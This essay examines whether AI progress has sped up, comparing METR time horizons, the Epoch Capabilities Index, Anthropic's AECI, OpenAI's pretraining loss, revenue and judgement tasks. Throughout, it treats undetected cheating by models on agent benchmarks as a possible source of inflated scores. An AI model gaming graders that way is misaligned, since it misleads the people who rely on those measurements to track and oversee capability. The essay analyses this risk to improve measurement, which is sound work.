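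A chart should also mark the limit beyond which its measurements are unreliable. METR warns that this limit is 16 hours for Time Horizon 1.1, and forecasts should show it too. At 131 days per doubling, the time horizon would take more than 14 months to grow from 16 hours to 167. A forecaster who uses that suite to date the 167-hour milestone should mark those months as extrapolation and say which harder tasks will test the prediction.

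## Checking a revised trend against other measures

One way to test a revised trend is to use harder tasks. Another is to check whether measures with different weaknesses show progress speeding up at the same time. The second check is of little use if the error that distorted the trend line would also have distorted the other measure.

Suppose a reviser thinks a recent speed-up in time horizons is equally likely to be real or the result of undetected cheating, and then finds a speed-up in another measure. If cheating can't affect that measure, it might show a speed-up 80% of the time when progress really is faster and 20% of the time when it isn't. The odds that the speed-up in time horizons is real then rise from even to 4 to 1. If the other measure is instead an agent benchmark on which the same cheating would produce a speed-up 70% of the time, the odds rise only to 8 to 7.

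The table shows which problems from the audits can directly affect the main alternatives.

| Measure | Cheating | Faulty tests | Leaked answers | Wrong task lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of many benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pretraining loss (how well a model predicts unseen text) | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI companies' revenue | No | No | No | No |
| Open-ended work judged by people | Possibly | No | Possibly | No |

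These measures have different units, so a reviser can't compare their slopes directly. The usual solution is to divide each measure's recent slope by its earlier slope and compare the ratios. This comparison is only approximate, because a line that is straight on one scale may curve on another.

### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The index used nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A model ranks as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark ranks as harder if capable models do badly on it. Epoch AI estimates capability and difficulty together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test.

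The method is item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, comes from educational testing, where students may sit different exams. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

p = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of C and the logarithm of human working time in place of D. Because Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' scores, errors in human times don't enter the index. Errors in METR's tasks didn't either, at least at launch, because METR's benchmarks were not among the inputs, according to a comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

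The fit also reduces the effect of some errors on the capability estimates. If weak tests raise every model's log-odds on one benchmark by the same amount, δ, the benchmark's estimated difficulty falls by δ/α and no model's estimated capability changes. If only the newest model has an inflated score on that benchmark, its estimated capability rises, but its results on other benchmarks limit the increase. Errors that grow with release date across many benchmarks don't cancel out, as would happen if cheating on agent benchmarks increased.

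Nobody appears to have counted the faulty component benchmarks, but a rough calculation shows how much the faults could matter. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, the best score rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 13 points a year. If a quarter of the newest model's benchmarks each overstated its capability by four points, and all its benchmarks counted equally, its index score would be one point too high, which is about four weeks of progress.

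The index is too imprecise to check small corrections to a single model's level. GPT-5.3 Codex's interval runs from 153.7 to 159.7, which is five and a half months of progress at that rate. The private-task correction to Claude Opus 4.6 was smaller, at about three months. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a revised method that gives better-justified intervals and allows direct comparisons between models.

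The index's components also change, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports seven additions in July. New components keep the index from saturating, but only models tested on both connect them to the old ones, so leaked answers on an old benchmark can distort the scores of later models.

*BRIDGE* (2026) used a similar method to estimate how long tasks take people. It inferred task difficulty from models' results on several benchmarks and found that difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. On that scale, the 50% horizon doubled about every six months, close to METR's long-run figure of 196 days. This makes it less likely that the long-run trend is an artifact of METR's task suite. But *BRIDGE* still relies on human times to convert difficulty into hours, and cheating or leaked answers could inflate the model results.

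### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration used the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. Epoch fitted each candidate curve to the data up to a given date, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

On the three measures that accelerated, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and another to all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the study supports a speed-up but does not establish how fast progress now is.

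The choice of models matters because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Epoch AI found the speed-up whether it used record-setting models, the main numbered releases, or either of two daily series. One daily series repeated the current record until a model beat it, and the other followed a straight line from each record to the next.

Only two of the three accelerating measures can be used to check the time horizon trend, because the third is the time horizon itself. Since those two also accelerated, it is unlikely that METR's task lengths or curve fitting produced the speed-up. They can't rule out an error common to automatically graded tests, because all three measures consist mainly of programming and maths problems. Developers have trained models heavily on such problems, where a program can check the answer and reward the model.

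A single straight line fitted the WeirdML data best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which leaves fewer ways to cheat than on a typical agent benchmark. The result could therefore mean that cheating explains part of the speed-up on other benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests instead that developers have not concentrated their training on such restricted conditions. The data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the fit could have missed a real speed-up.

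### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff examined a more recent speed-up over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. For well-specified tasks, METR estimates that recent progress was roughly twice as fast as progress from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

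The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which includes unreleased models. Its growth rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of analysis adds to the uncertainty, as it does for time horizons. When METR included all developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Rescoring Anthropic's older models would test the first explanation.

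AECI is not affected by errors in human task times, but it shares the other weaknesses of benchmark indexes. Anthropic also supplied the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep competitors from using the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose when they depended on redacted material. METR also warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

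*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists what METR saw, including data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, internal benchmark scores and forecasts for a future model. Outsiders can't tell how much of this was independent of benchmarks. If the hidden pretraining data showed the same speed-up, for example, the case for it would be much stronger than it looks from AECI.

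Mowshowitz also notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate before and after it. The internal models make that harder to believe. However, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different selections of models in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted well. Two of the internal models share dates with public ones and score within two points of them, so they may be versions of the same models and add little new information.

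AECI has been rising by 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times its earlier rate of about 15 points a year. If the lasting rate is 1.63 times the earlier one, the next 29 points will take 14 months instead of 12. A forecaster who expects more jumps like Mythos would predict a shorter wait.

A different objection is that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist points out that the slope of the best models' ECI scores roughly doubled in 2024, mainly because OpenAI's models sped up. Anthropic's slope doubled only in late 2025, so each company sped up once, by about the same factor.

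METR partly agrees, since it thinks other causes besides AI assistance contributed to the start of Anthropic's speed-up. Its 80% estimate for AI's share applies only to the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this acceleration. The next year of data could help distinguish the explanations. After OpenAI's speed-up, its progress continued at a roughly steady rate. If AI is improving its own development, progress should instead keep accelerating, unless new ideas become harder to find at the same pace.

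Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a check that doesn't use benchmarks. If better methods alone have doubled the overall pace, and computing power has kept growing at its old rate, methods must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. If researchers' labour and computing power contribute equally to finding those methods, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that pace takes nine times the labour. Allowing for discoveries getting harder, Cotra puts the required increase in labour at roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report.

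The match depends heavily on the benchmark estimate. With METR's all-developer ratio of 1.4, the same assumptions imply that only 2.6 to 3.2 times the labour is needed, before allowing for harder discoveries. Staff reports are probably too high as well, so the match only modestly supports a twofold speed-up.

### Pretraining loss and revenue

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. Researchers test it on text they kept out of the training data, split into short pieces called tokens. For N tokens, the loss, or log-perplexity, is

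L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token, given the text before it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. No agent acts and no grader decides whether it succeeded, so cheating and faulty tests can't affect the result.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss curve in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The curve covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Pachocki proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on loss and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

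In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Nine months at the later rate lowers loss by 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article, gives METR's range as four to ten.

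Loss has its own measurement problems. Training on similar code could improve predictions of OpenAI's codebase without an equal improvement elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The chart also may not correct for a change in how models after GPT-4 split text. If a new method splits the same text into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by about 5% even though the model predicts the whole text equally well. Failing to correct for this could have made the early line too flat and exaggerated the later acceleration.

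The link between loss and completed work is weak. OpenAI's loss changed little over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but METR's time horizon estimate rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 3.5 hours for GPT-5. Kaplan explains that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Techkoll reports Kaplan's view that reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on measures such as the ECI while barely changing the loss.

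In 2026 the two kinds of measure disagreed in the opposite way. Loss began falling much faster, but neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), which METR included in its November update by Kinniment and colleagues, showed a matching change. If the MCI uses the same runs as the time horizons, undetected cheating would affect both, so agreement between them would add little evidence for the revised trend.

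Techkoll reports that METR suggested a possible explanation for the mismatch in a research note of 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and both indexes let them write at length. If models' use of those tokens improved more slowly while their prediction improved faster, the indexes could keep rising at a steady rate.

The sudden fall in loss may also have been a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once, around March 2026. If so, the average over the whole period, between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, is a better guide to the future. It is about twice the earlier rate but less than a third of the recent one. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 and that its curve shows a less distinct acceleration, which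 fits this explanation. The two companies used different data, though, so their slopes aren't directly comparable.

The fall in loss is still good evidence that OpenAI's base models improved, since no agent could have faked it by cheating. But loss doesn't measure the length of the tasks the models can complete, so it can't confirm a particular doubling time.

Revenue is closer to useful work because customers decide whether AI is worth paying for. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Part of the acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because its revenue was growing tenfold a year while OpenAI's was growing three- to fourfold.

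Suppose one AI company's revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and another's grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in a year when the faster-growing company starts with a fifth of the total, and 6.75-fold when it starts with half, even though neither company's growth has sped up. Revenue also depends on prices, marketing and how quickly businesses adopt new products. Revenue growth supports the claim that AI is becoming more useful, but it's a poor test of whether time horizons double every three months or every six.

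### Work that needs judgement

In METR's November update, models fell short at designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, which are open-ended tasks that a program can't easily check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but thought a fuller understanding would need much more work.

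The strongest reason to think the main trend overstates general progress is that training and testing favour the same kind of task. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and METR's time-horizon tasks need a grader too. A model can therefore improve quickly on these tasks while improving slowly at, for example, choosing research directions. WeirdML's steady trend and the large share of working patches that maintainers would reject both fit this view. So does Naam's finding that AI's horizon on OpenAI's own work was far shorter than benchmarks implied and was growing more slowly.

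Worse results on judgement tasks show that models are less capable at them, but a growth forecast depends on how fast models are improving. Claude Opus 5.5 came much closer to METR's bar for a useful evaluation than models had a year earlier, so judgement may be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point. METR also never claimed that its main trend describes all work, so these results undermine applying the trend to jobs in general more than they undermine the measurements.

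A strict pass mark can hide a lot of progress. Suppose the quality of a model's evaluation designs follows a bell curve, and the pass mark is three standard deviations above the average. About one design in 740 will pass. If the average rises by one standard deviation over the next year, about one in 44 will pass, and there is still a 63% chance that 20 designs will all fail. After another year of the same improvement, about three of the 20 will pass. The results would look like two years of failure and then a sudden success, even though quality had risen steadily.

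Judgement tasks therefore need graded scores, and reviewers should assess old and new models together without knowing which is which. One existing test with graded scores uses Redwood Research's dataset of 1,461 arguments and 2,140 expert ratings, covering areas such as philosophy and AI safety. Epoch AI reports how closely each model's ratings correlate with the experts'. Disagreement among experts limits how high a model can score. If two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.5, even a model that perfectly predicted their shared judgement would reach only about 0.71 against a single expert. More ratings per argument would raise that limit and could make it clearer whether judgement is improving as quickly as coding.
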